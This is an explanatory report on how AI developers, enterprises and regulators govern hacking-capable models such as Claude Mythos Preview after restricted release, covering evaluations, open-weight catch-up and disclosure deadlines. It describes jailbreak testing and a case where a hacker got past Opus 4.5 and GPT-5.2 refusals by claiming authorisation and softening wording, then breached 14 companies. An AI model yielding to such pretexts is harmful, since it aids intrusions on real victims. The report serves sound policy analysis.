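# Governance of AI cyber tools after restricted release: developers, enterprises and regulators

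## What is a restricted release, and whom does it involve?

A restricted release makes an AI model available only to selected or vetted users. The best-known case began on 7 April 2026, when the AI company Anthropic gave about fifty organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model with unusual skill at breaking into software. Anthropic said it had no plans to offer the model generally. It wanted those organisations to find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had a comparable tool. Anthropic has since expanded access several times, and its rival OpenAI has released hacking-capable models on similar terms.

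### From flaw to exploit to patch

All software contains bugs, most of which do little harm. A vulnerability is a bug that an attacker could use. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, gives the example of a buffer overflow, where a program can write more data than the memory set aside for it will hold. An attacker who knows about such a flaw must still work out which input will corrupt the memory so that the program crashes or, much worse, runs the attacker's own instructions. Working code that does this is called an exploit. Some exploits have to combine several vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the announcement of the April release, describes how Mythos Preview combined several in the Linux kernel, the core of the system that runs most of the world's servers, to go from an ordinary user's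 access to complete control of the machine.

Discovering a flaw is also the first step in repairing it. Under coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a flaw reports it privately to the software maker (the company or project whose code contains it) and publishes the details only after a fix or a fixed period. The software maker writes a patch, which protects only the machines where it is installed. AI models produce so many candidate flaws that the findings need to be sorted and validated before they are reported. Anthropic (2026) works with outside security firms that do this, and human-reviewed reports then go to the software makers. For flaws that were still unpatched in April, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash of the details, a short fingerprint that can later prove the company already had the text but can't be used to reconstruct it.

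A zero-day, the worst case for defenders, is a vulnerability that attackers are already using when it becomes public, before any patch exists. Anthropic uses the term more broadly, for any flaw unknown to the software's maker, so its April statement that Mythos Preview had found "thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities" does not mean that attackers were using them.

Defenders and attackers look for flaws in the same way. Defenders often need a working exploit too, because it shows that a suspected flaw is real and how much damage it could do. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks both tried Mythos Preview on their own code. In reports collected by Epoch AI, they said the model could chain minor bugs into a serious exploit, which helped them decide which minor bugs to fix. A developer (the company that trains a model) therefore cannot simply remove the attacking skill and keep the defensive one.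 Both skills can also emerge without the developer aiming for them. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's hacking ability to its general strength in coding and reasoning, which every developer is trying to improve.

### What a developer controls after release

Users reach a closed model only through a service its developer controls, so every request and answer passes through the developer's systems. This lets the developer check for misuse, as Anthropic does with Fable 5, which it opened to the public in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), separate AI systems called classifiers check requests for signs of misuse. When they flag a request that concerns cybersecurity, a weaker model answers it and the user is told of the switch. Anthropic also keeps all traffic for 30 days to spot attacks spread over many requests. Such measures, along with trained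 refusals and account bans, are called safeguards.

Users look for jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing or packaging a request to get past a model's safeguards. Anthropic invited outside hackers to try this on Fable 5, and they spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, one that works as if the safeguards were absent. But the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, made progress towards one in a brief session. Anthropic concedes that preventing all jailbreaks is probably impossible, and aims to make the remaining ones slow and costly enough to catch. With a closed model, it can respond by tightening a classifier overnight, closing an account, or withdrawing the model from everyone.

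None of this holds for an open-weight model, because anyone can download, run and modify its weights, the trained numbers that determine how it behaves. The developer can't see requests, close accounts or recall copies that people have already downloaded, and a user with some skill can train the model to stop refusing requests. A restricted release is therefore possible only with a closed model, and it keeps a capability scarce only until an open-weight model matches it, which has so far taken months rather than years.

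### The releases of 2026

News of Mythos came out by accident in March 2026, through a draft blog post that Anthropic had left publicly accessible. The draft described the model as far ahead of any other in cyber capabilities. After the first report, shares in CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and five other security companies fell 5% to 11%, according to *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access* (Nolan, 2026).

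The formal launch followed on 7 April under the name Project Glasswing. Anthropic named twelve launch partners, including itself. Seven were large technology companies, namely Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services, the chipmakers NVIDIA and Broadcom, and the network-equipment maker Cisco. The others were the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase and the non-profit Linux Foundation. Over 40 further organisations that build or maintain critical software also received the model, to scan their own code and open-source code. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) that the model reads and $125 per million that it writes. It also gave $4 million in cash to open-source security groups. In return, the partners were to use the model for defensive work and share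 what they learned "to the extent they're able". Anthropic made a firmer promise to publish a report within 90 days on the lessons learned and whatever fixes it could disclose.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had also joined. Each new organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before joining. Anthropic estimates in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It also wrote that general release would need highly robust safeguards that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other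 developer had yet built.

One week later, on 9 June, Anthropic judged its safeguards good enough and released a single underlying model as Fable 5 for the public, with the classifiers described above, and as Mythos 5 for Glasswing members, with the cyber safeguards lifted. On 2 June it had asked for safeguards that were both strong and precise. The two statements can be reconciled because Fable 5's safeguards were strong but imprecise, catching harmless requests along with dangerous ones. Both models went offline on 12 June under a US export-control directive and came back on 1 July (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*).

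From 21 August, Anthropic gave business customers more indirect access to Mythos 5. They could have it scan their code inside a product called Claude Security, which returns findings and suggested fixes but does not let the customer instruct the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the riskiest behaviour occurs when a user can steer the model directly, and that someone who receives only a patch has much less to misuse.

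On 6 October Anthropic folded Glasswing into its existing Cyber Verification Program. This replaced a list of invited partners with vetted access, a standing programme that gives approved users a model with fewer cyber safeguards than the public version. Security teams and individual researchers can now apply for one of three tiers, described in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). The current models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, were released on 9 November and are again one model with and without the safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists the price as $8 and $40 per million tokens, about a third of what Mythos Preview cost in April. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.2 is better at finding vulnerabilities, according to *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026).

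In April, OpenAI's parallel programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, offered vetted users the more permissive GPT-5.4-Cyber, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). In November, the company introduced GPT-6 Cyber, at first for a small number of approved customers, according to Shao's *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (2026).

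### How capable was Mythos Preview?

AISI's tests mattered because much of the alarm in April rested on Anthropic's account of its own model. One of the two kinds of test the institute used was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve hidden text. No model could complete AISI's expert-level exercises before April 2025. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time.

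Such exercises test one skill at a time, whereas a real intrusion takes dozens of steps across many machines. Testers therefore use cyber ranges, which are simulated networks, to measure whether a model can complete a whole attack. AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a corporate network and has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. The institute estimates that a human would need 20 hours to finish it. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts, and it averaged 22 steps per attempt. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

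The range was an easy target in important ways. AISI gave the model network access at the outset, there were no active defenders or defensive software, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access, and declined to say whether it could attack well-defended ones. This finding is narrower than many of the headlines suggested, though a great many organisations run small, weakly defended networks.

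In another respect, the first results were too low. AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, "Cooling Tower", which the earlier version had never completed, in 3 of 10. According to Epoch AI, Glasswing partners received the newer version. On a separate set of shorter tasks, the newer results in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* show that Mythos Preview solved the six longest on every attempt, though each would take an expert eight hours or more. These tasks were now too easy to show the model's limits.

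Epoch AI's review, published on 11 June, is more reserved. Its main contribution is to separate finding flaws from exploiting them. It found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws. On an index of about fifteen benchmarks, Mythos Preview was around 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead.

The evidence on finding flaws is much harder to interpret. The number of serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 notable organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. The rise could reflect a far better model, more spending, or both. Glasswing brought up to $100 million in credits, and Epoch AI points out that older models might have found many of the same flaws if anyone had spent as much on running them. The security startup AISLE claims that even some small open models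 can recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had showcased. Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited code library whose maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners. Epoch AI thinks the model's advantage in discovery probably lies in fewer false alarms and better judgement of severity, both of which save people time.

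It still concluded that the capabilities "aren't just 'hype'", and that wide availability would force software makers to patch much faster. The evidence seems to support this. A model that cheaply turns known flaws into working exploits already shortens the time defenders have to respond, so the case for caution in April did not depend on Mythos Preview finding flaws that nothing else could find. The figures also describe a model that Anthropic has since replaced with stronger ones.

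### The parties

The developer decides who gets the model and which safeguards stay on. The software maker, which may be Microsoft or a few volunteers who maintain a library, receives the vulnerability reports and has to write the patches. A deploying enterprise runs the tool on its own systems or its clients' systems. It might be a bank scanning its payment software or a security firm that a hospital has hired to test its network. One company can hold several of these roles. Google, for example, trains AI models and maintains widely used software, which it joined Glasswing to scan.

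Regulators can set binding rules for all three, but governments have so far also worked with developers. AISI did so when it tested Mythos Preview, and US officials do so when Anthropic decides how far to expand access.

The public depends on developers, enterprises and regulators but has had no part in the decisions. *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, published on Schneier on Security, argues that a company with finite staff, budget and expertise will miss things, and that when a missed flaw is in the software of a hospital or a power grid, people "who never had a say" will bear the consequences. It argues that decisions about releasing such models are more than one company's responsibility and predicts that they will lead, probably slowly, to regulation.

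## Why is limiting access seen as a temporary measure?

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to give defenders a head start, which assumes that attackers will soon have something comparable. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner explains why they will.

### Why a ban gets harder to keep

Toner begins by observing that the cost of training the best model keeps rising, but the cost of matching a given level of performance falls fast once somebody has reached it. A task that at first needs a world-class computing cluster will often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later.

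A policy can target the frontier, meaning whichever models are the most capable at the time, or a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice hack a power grid. Frontier models stay few and expensive, so a government has some chance of knowing who is building them. Toner treats dangerous hacking as a fixed capability. A utility with old, unpatched software is just as exposed to a given model two years after its release as on the day it came out, and by then far more people can afford to run it.

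A ban on access to a given level of capability therefore has to cover more people every year. Toner compares this with an imaginary history of nuclear weapons in which a bomb needs less and less uranium. Inspectors could begin with enrichment plants, but they would end up watching anyone who owned a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more invasive and less effective.

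Some people reply that the frontier is still what matters, because defenders with the best model can protect themselves against anything weaker. Toner thinks this works to some extent in some cases. It depends on defenders using the better model, and many hospitals and water companies do not install even the patches they already have.

### The case for lasting nonproliferation

Toner was answering a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. They want to keep malicious actors from getting AI that could cause a catastrophe, and to do so indefinitely. As Toner explains it, the reasoning for such a policy is that AI will make it much easier to attack critical infrastructure or build a new bioweapon, that enough people would try, and that society cannot reliably stop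 them. A single success could kill thousands or even millions. Hendrycks and his co-authors therefore propose tracking advanced chips, securing the weights of dangerous models and building in safeguards against misuse.

Toner finds these premises basically right and rejects only the conclusion. But she acknowledges that showing a ban would fail does not make it safe for everyone to have the capability, and she criticises open-source advocates who argue only that a ban would fail.

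The disagreement depends largely on how fast ordinary organisations can improve their defences. If power companies need ten years, a delay of a few months achieves little, and even an intrusive system of control might be justified for as long as it worked. If most of the work takes a year or two, a short delay is valuable and permanent controls are hard to justify. Toner doesn't claim to know that adaptation will be fast enough, and she says she does not like our chances if AI advances very quickly and several threats arrive together.

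Both sides of the debate over nonproliferation want a delay. Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability's first appearance in a closed model and its arrival in models that anyone can run. During this time, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. She sees delaying wide availability and forecasting the capability earlier as two ways to lengthen the buffer. She approves of the practice of keeping new models private for a time. She has also found that many supporters of nonproliferation, when pressed, want to delay open releases by a year or two, not ban them permanently.

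### How far open-weight models lag behind

AISI estimates the window by giving an open-weight model a set of tasks, finding a closed model with a similar score, and counting the months between their release dates. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, reports the results for two models from Chinese developers, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

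The main test had 70 short tasks in areas such as web exploitation, cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). Eighteen tasks suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, eight normally require at least ten years in the field, and the rest fall in between. Each model had five attempts at every task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models from four months earlier, and V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

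AISI also ran both models on The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack that Mythos Preview had been the first to complete. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. Over ten runs it got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse. From both kinds of test, AISI estimated the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months it had measured for open models released between January and September 2025. It treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence, partly because it has few of them and partly because a model that stalls may either lack the hacking skill for the next step or have lost track of a long plan.

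The open models were also cheaper to run. On tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro cost $0.28. These figures are based on advertised prices for running the models, whereas Toner's argument is mainly about the cost of building them. But the running cost is what matters to an attacker who downloads a model someone else has trained.

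AISI could not tell from this whether open models would soon repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. A first indication came the same month from Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released on 16 July, with the weights to follow by 27 July. AISI tested it with its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In their joint assessment, UK AISI / CAISI (2026), K3 performed better than GLM-5.2 but well below the leading closed models. It reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, against 28.5 for the most capable US models.

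The difference was larger on ExploitBench, which uses 41 real vulnerabilities in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. The most capable closed models achieved this for an average of 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities, while K3 achieved it for none.

Even so, K3 completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts. Mythos Preview had caused alarm in April by completing it three times in ten, and an attacker who can keep retrying does not need a reliable model. The length of the window therefore depends on whether it ends when another model first succeeds or when one matches Mythos Preview's success rate.

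Moonshot released its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October and its weights in November. AISI compared it with Mythos 5 on three new ranges that have stronger security than The Last Ones, and reported on 8 December that the two performed comparably (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). AISI tested Mythos 5 with its safeguards off, whereas K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks as released.

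The first of these ranges, Doing Life, imitates a small company network with antivirus software on every machine. The model starts inside the network and must complete 23 steps. Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that K3.1 Pro completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10. In a harder version, the model starts outside the network with no password and can attack only a vulnerable website. K3.1 Pro completed this version once. Faisal (2026) reports in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* that Mythos 5 never completed it but reached step 21. Neither model completed the third and hardest range, Zero Energy, in 12 attempts each.

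These scores come from too few attempts to rank the two models. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate of about 7% to 65%, and two in ten with a rate of 3% to 56%. Still, a large advantage for Mythos 5 on these test ranges is unlikely given the scores. AISI concluded that the lag had "broadly held" while the level of skill available to everyone had risen.

Each successful K3.1 Pro run cost about $42, but an attacker would also have to pay for failed runs. If failed runs cost the same, one complete attack would cost about $140 on Doing Life and $420 on the harder version, which a small criminal group could easily afford.

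### Counting the days

Moonshot had promised to release the weights of K3.1 Pro by 4 November. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed on 5 November that they were on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. The weights were therefore available within 149 days of the release of Mythos 5 and within 212 days of the release of Mythos Preview.

AISI's December test supports the shorter count because it used Mythos 5 for comparison. The longer count is better read as an upper limit. Epoch AI describes Mythos 5 as a modest improvement on Mythos Preview in cyber benchmarks, so an open model that equals Mythos 5 on the ranges has probably also caught up with Mythos Preview there. Open models may have reached that point before November, but probably not as early as July, when K3 still fell short of Mythos Preview's average on The Last Ones.

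In June, Anthropic forecast that comparable capabilities would spread in 6 to 12 months. K3.1 Pro arrived about five months after the release of Mythos 5, roughly a month sooner than the low end of that range.

Defenders who joined later had less time, as the dates of Anthropic's successive expansions show.

| Who gained access | Date in 2026 | Days until 5 November |
|---|---|---|
| First Glasswing partners (Mythos Preview) | 7 April | 212 |
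| About 150 further organisations | 2 June | 156 |
| Glasswing members moving to Mythos 5 | 9 June | 149 |
| Business customers scanning code through Claude Security | 21 August | 76 |
| Applicants to the widened Cyber Verification Program | 6 October | 30 |

The US export-control directive also took Mythos 5 offline for 19 of its 149 days.

Coordinated disclosure commonly gives a software maker 90 days to patch a reported flaw. A maker that received a report after 7 August could still have been working on the patch, within the agreed time, when the weights appeared on 5 November.

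Users then have to install the patch. If they take 30 days, the last safe date to report a flaw moves back to 8 July. The first Glasswing partners had three months before that date to search their code, while anyone who relied on Mythos 5 had about ten days when the model was online. This estimate is cautious because 90 days is a limit and many fixes come sooner. But owners of medical devices or factory controllers can seldom install anything within a month, so their last safe date is earlier.

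### How the capability spreads

One developer's decision to limit access does not bind its rivals, and those with closed models are usually the quickest to catch up. Barely three weeks after the launch of Mythos Preview, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 also beat Mythos Preview on a range of capture-the-flag tasks, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026).

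A rival's closed model still has safeguards, but these can be weak. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, describes a hacker who broke into at least 14 companies using Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. OALABS Research, which obtained his working files, judged him not very skilled. He told the models that he was a security tester with permission, and in more than 1,000 sessions GPT-5.2 flagged one violation and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time, he toned down the wording, repeated that he was authorised, and got his answer. Uren argues that legitimate testing and criminal hacking look the same unless one knows who is asking and why.

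The OALABS case also bears on how much restricted release contributes to the window before open-weight models catch up. Open-weight models would trail closed ones even if every developer sold its best model to the public on the first day. Restricted release limits use of the capability in the meantime to a vetted group, rather than anyone who can get past the public safeguards. It adds little protection against misuse if those safeguards are strong, but a good deal if they are as weak as in the OALABS case.

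Open-weight developers can catch up sooner through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. The Decoder suggests that this could explain why Kimi K3 did well on standard benchmarks and badly on exploits. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced attack requests, so a training set built from Claude's answers would contain few answers to such requests. If this is right, safeguards slow the spread of a capability as well as its misuse, but it is a conjecture about how Moonshot trained K3. Developers can also improve their models without distillation. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* attributes the later model's gains to much more computing power in the last stage of training, where the model learned by trial and error in hundreds of subject areas.

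Theft would remove the delay that limiting access creates, because anyone who copies a closed model's weights has its full capabilities outside its developer's control. Hendrycks and his co-authors want to secure weights for this reason, and Toner accepts that such security can have a place in a strategy of buying time.

Finally, existing open models can become more dangerous without any new release. Good software around a model, such as code that divides a search for bugs into small jobs and tests each result, can help it do more than its benchmark scores suggest. Uren reports that vulnerability researchers are getting better at finding bugs with open models that are well behind the frontier. AISI made no special effort of this sort in its July study and thinks its figures slightly understate what the open models could do. Toner considers a sudden advance in such techniques one way her own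 strategy could fail.

### How firm is the estimate?

The new ranges, like The Last Ones, have no active defenders, so completing one does not show that a model could break into a real bank. This matters less for the estimated lag between open and closed models, because both were tested on the same undefended networks. The estimate would be wrong only if one were much better than the other at avoiding detection, which the ranges do not test.

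A bigger doubt concerns exploit development, which Faisal notes the December test did not measure separately. Epoch AI found Mythos Preview's clearest advance in this skill, and K3 trailed badly in it in July. K3.1 Pro may have caught up there as well, but the five-month figure is for attacks on simulated networks, and those results alone do not establish that.

The lag between closed and open models can also vary, so adding it to the date of the next closed release won't reliably predict when open models will catch up. Each estimate of the lag rests on one or two open models, and the next lag depends on whether a handful of companies, most of them Chinese, keep publishing their best work, a policy they can change. In October, China proposed export controls that would ban the export of AI technology for generating malware and restrict AI tools for finding vulnerabilities. The later discussion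 of shared responsibility considers how far such rules could reach open-weight models.

Moonshot says it removed cyber-related material from the data and practice environments used to develop K3.1 Pro, while keeping general coding skills. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the filtered model scored 81.0% on the company's internal test of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, against 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. The filtered model therefore failed twice as often, at 19% compared with 9.5%.

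That is a real reduction, and it shows that an open-weight developer can influence the length of the window. But the filtered model still beat its predecessor on the same test and matched Mythos 5 on AISI's ranges. Much of the hacking ability seems to come with general coding skill, as Anthropic had found with Mythos Preview. People who download the weights can also train the model further on the material that Moonshot left out.

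Moonshot's stated aim is modest. It does not want to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". That frontier includes closed models, so Moonshot can meet this aim and still publish weights that match everything its rivals' closed models could do a few months earlier.

### Is the debate about access already moot?

Uren sees limiting access as temporary because he thinks ordinary hacking no longer requires a frontier model, and he calls the attempt to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". He was writing on 26 June, days after the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, had called on organisations to prepare for AI-driven attacks. The alliance estimated the time available as "not years, it is months". Uren argues that governments should spend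 less effort on guardrails and export bans and more on securing public and private networks, to prepare for a time when everyone has a model as good as Mythos 5 on their desktop computer.

A preparation window protects people only from new threats, not from ordinary hacking. A company with weak passwords was at risk before Mythos Preview and would still be at risk without it. The man in the OALABS case needed nothing better than the models of late 2025, and Uren believes the same man could now do as well with an open model on his own machine.

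He was early about the stronger models. The weights of K3.1 Pro came out 132 days after his article, and the model is far too large for a personal computer. Models in its class have about three trillion parameters, which would take up 1.5 terabytes of memory even at half a byte each. Criminals can rent the hardware, so the practical barrier is low, but this is not yet the situation he describes.

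Uren's remedy, better security across government and industry, also takes time. He calls it "a heavy lift", and a delay gives organisations some of the months they need, though they may not use them well. If the finder starts early, 149 days is enough to disclose a flaw, fix it and install the patch. There is also some evidence that the worst had not begun when the 149 days ended. In early November, experts had not yet seen exploitation rise to match the surge in newly discovered flaws, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. That could mean that limits on access had helped, or only that attackers are slow to change methods that still work.

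Each new level of capability also reopens the question of access. A week before AISI published its results for K3.1 Pro, it reported that two newer closed models had solved Zero Energy, the range that neither K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 solved. AISI had not built a deliberate route to compromise into that network, but AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models, with their safeguards switched off, found their own way through in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra did so at a median cost of $168, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*.

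Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that advises organisations on defending their networks, expects open-weight models to reach this level in 2027. It based this forecast on a lag of four to six months. Counting AISI's slightly wider range from the release of GPT-6.2 Astra in November gives a date between March and June.

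## Did early access help defenders find and repair flaws?

Companies with early access to Mythos Preview published far more flaws in their own software and repaired them about as quickly as before. Open-source projects, many of them run by volunteers, have struggled more. By November 2026 they had patched about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Attackers do not seem to have used the extra flaws, but the number of flaws they did use has not clearly fallen. Nobody has measured how many users installed the patches.

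### From private report to installed patch

Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, uses public records of software flaws to study the effects of Project Glasswing. Someone who finds a flaw first reports it privately. They may write to the software maker directly, go through a bug bounty programme (which pays outsiders for valid reports), or use a coordinator such as the Zero Day Initiative. An authorised issuer then reserves a number for the flaw in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, the international register. Large companies such as Microsoft issue their own numbers. The issuer usually publishes the record when the software maker releases a fix, which users can then install.

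Each of these parties can cause delays. The finder has to check that the flaw is real, and Anthropic says this human checking limits how fast it can report what its models find, even with six outside security firms helping. The software maker may not reply, or may hold the fix until its next scheduled release, which comes monthly at Microsoft and quarterly at Oracle. Issuers of identifiers also fall behind. VulDB, which assigns them for independent researchers, issued 172 for Chinese products in April 2026 and only 18 in July.

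Open-source maintainers are often the slowest to fix flaws because they have few people to do the work. Microsoft can move engineers onto a backlog, but two people who maintain a library in their spare time have no one else to assign. Several maintainers told Anthropic in the spring that they were badly short of capacity, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly so they could keep up with patching. They were already sorting through many poor AI-generated bug reports from other people.

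The last delay is the time users take to install a fix after its release. Natalie Silvanovich of Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers, calls this the "patch gap" in *Policy and Disclosure* (2026). Attackers can compare the old code with the new to work out what the patch repairs. AI models have made this so fast that she recommends assuming an exploit exists as soon as the patch does. A new patch therefore temporarily increases the danger to anyone who has not installed it.

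### How long a flaw may stay secret

Publication deadlines put pressure on slow software makers. Anthropic's limit is the usual 90 days for reports made in 2026. For reports from 1 January 2027, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the limit to 30 days for flaws of high or critical severity and 45 days for others. After a patch comes out, Anthropic will wait 30 days instead of 45 before publishing full technical details. If a maintainer doesn't answer, Anthropic will aim to bring in an outside coordinator after 15 days instead of 30.

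Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* allows a software maker that is making progress to ask for another 14 days. Anthropic also promises to agree on a manageable pace with a project before sending it a large batch of flaws, and to negotiate separate dates for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure systems. If attackers are already using a flaw, the limit is still seven days.

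Anthropic's reason for the change is that other people are now more likely to find the same flaw. Ninety days of secrecy made sense when a flaw was likely to stay unknown that long, but now someone else with a similar model, possibly a criminal, may find it within weeks.

Project Zero is moving the same way but more slowly. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* sets a limit of 90 days now, 60 from February 2027 and 30 from January 2028. Project Zero publishes the flaw when the limit expires, even if no fix exists. Until November it allowed up to 30 extra days for users to install a patch, but Silvanovich argues that this gave a false sense of secrecy, because attackers could already read the patch.

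OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets no fixed period before publication. Private reporting is the default, and the company usually publishes only with the software maker's consent. It may publish without consent if, for example, attackers are using the flaw or the software maker has not acted diligently. An overloaded volunteer would probably prefer having no fixed deadline. But users may run flawed software for as long as the maker takes to fix it, and the risk to them grows as more people become able to find the same flaw. The policy predates Mythos Preview by about half a year, and OpenAI said at the time that it expected to change it substantially.

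### What the Glasswing firms disclosed

Thomas Mosk, of Queen Mary University of London, collected all 177,104 vulnerabilities published between January 2024 and October 2026, including 720 that appear only in China's national database. He compared 13 firms (the twelve launch partners and IBM, which joined in May) with 267 Chinese firms. Anthropic had barred companies with Chinese majority owners from all its models since September 2025, so no Chinese firm could have joined Glasswing.

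A simple before-and-after count would not have been enough, because AI tools were improving everywhere. Mosk used a method known as difference-in-differences, which measures how much more one group changed than another. If the Glasswing firms' disclosures had tripled while those of the Chinese firms rose by half, the method would credit access with a doubling, since 3 divided by 1.5 is 2. It relies on the assumption that without Glasswing both groups would have grown at the same rate. His main equation covers the six months on either side of the launch:

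log(1 + N) = firm effect + month effect + β × access

N is the number of flaws in a firm's products that became public in a month. The firm effect removes lasting differences between companies, and the month effect removes changes that affected all of them at once. "Access" is 1 for a Glasswing firm from the month it received the model and 0 otherwise, so β measures the effect of access. Mosk estimates β at 0.784. Since e to the power 0.784 is about 2.2, disclosures rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms. That is about 36 more flaws per firm each month, on top of a starting level of 29.

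The increase included high-impact flaws, those with above-median potential damage, which rose by about 150%. Memory errors, which AI finds easily because a crash confirms them, roughly doubled. Flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as missing permission checks, rose about as much.

The firms also do not seem to have been publishing a backlog of old reports. The median time between reserving an identifier and publishing it fell from 75 days to 22, and all of the growth was in flaws published less than three months after their identifiers were reserved. This evidence is a little weaker than it looks, because a company that finds its own flaw may not reserve an identifier until the fix is ready.

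Growth was very uneven. Google's monthly average rose from 70 before the launch to 671 between June and September, and Microsoft's rose from 100 to 592, while the Linux Foundation's barely changed. The estimate uses proportional growth at each organization, so Google and Microsoft do not dominate the result. Excluding Google, the estimate is still a doubling.

### How much of the rise came from Mythos Preview?

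The direction of the effect holds up well. When Mosk reran the analysis as if the launch had happened a year earlier, he found no effect. Leaving out any single Glasswing firm gives a rise of 100% to 140%, and using only the 27 Chinese technology companies he identified by name gives about 90%. He also looked for signs that China had told its firms to publish less after April, which would have exaggerated the effect, but the number of flaws that Chinese firms published themselves rose from 46 to 62 a month.

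The size of the effect is less certain. Chinese firms also could not use Claude Opus 4.6, the public model Anthropic released in February 2026. When Mosk allows for a separate change at the Glasswing firms from that month, the estimated effect of Mythos Preview falls to about 63%. This estimate may be too low, because partners already had Mythos Preview in March and the adjustment counts part of their early work with it as an effect of Opus.

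Mosk also compared the Glasswing firms with 26 large companies outside China, such as Oracle, Adobe and Intel. These companies could use the public American models, so this comparison better shows what Mythos Preview added. The Glasswing firms' rise relative to these companies was about 40%, which is only just distinguishable from zero by his usual test. He ended this comparison in May because some of the companies may have received access in June. The gap with the Chinese firms was also fairly small in April and May, at roughly 27% and 68%, so the shorter period probably explains much of the difference between the two comparisons.

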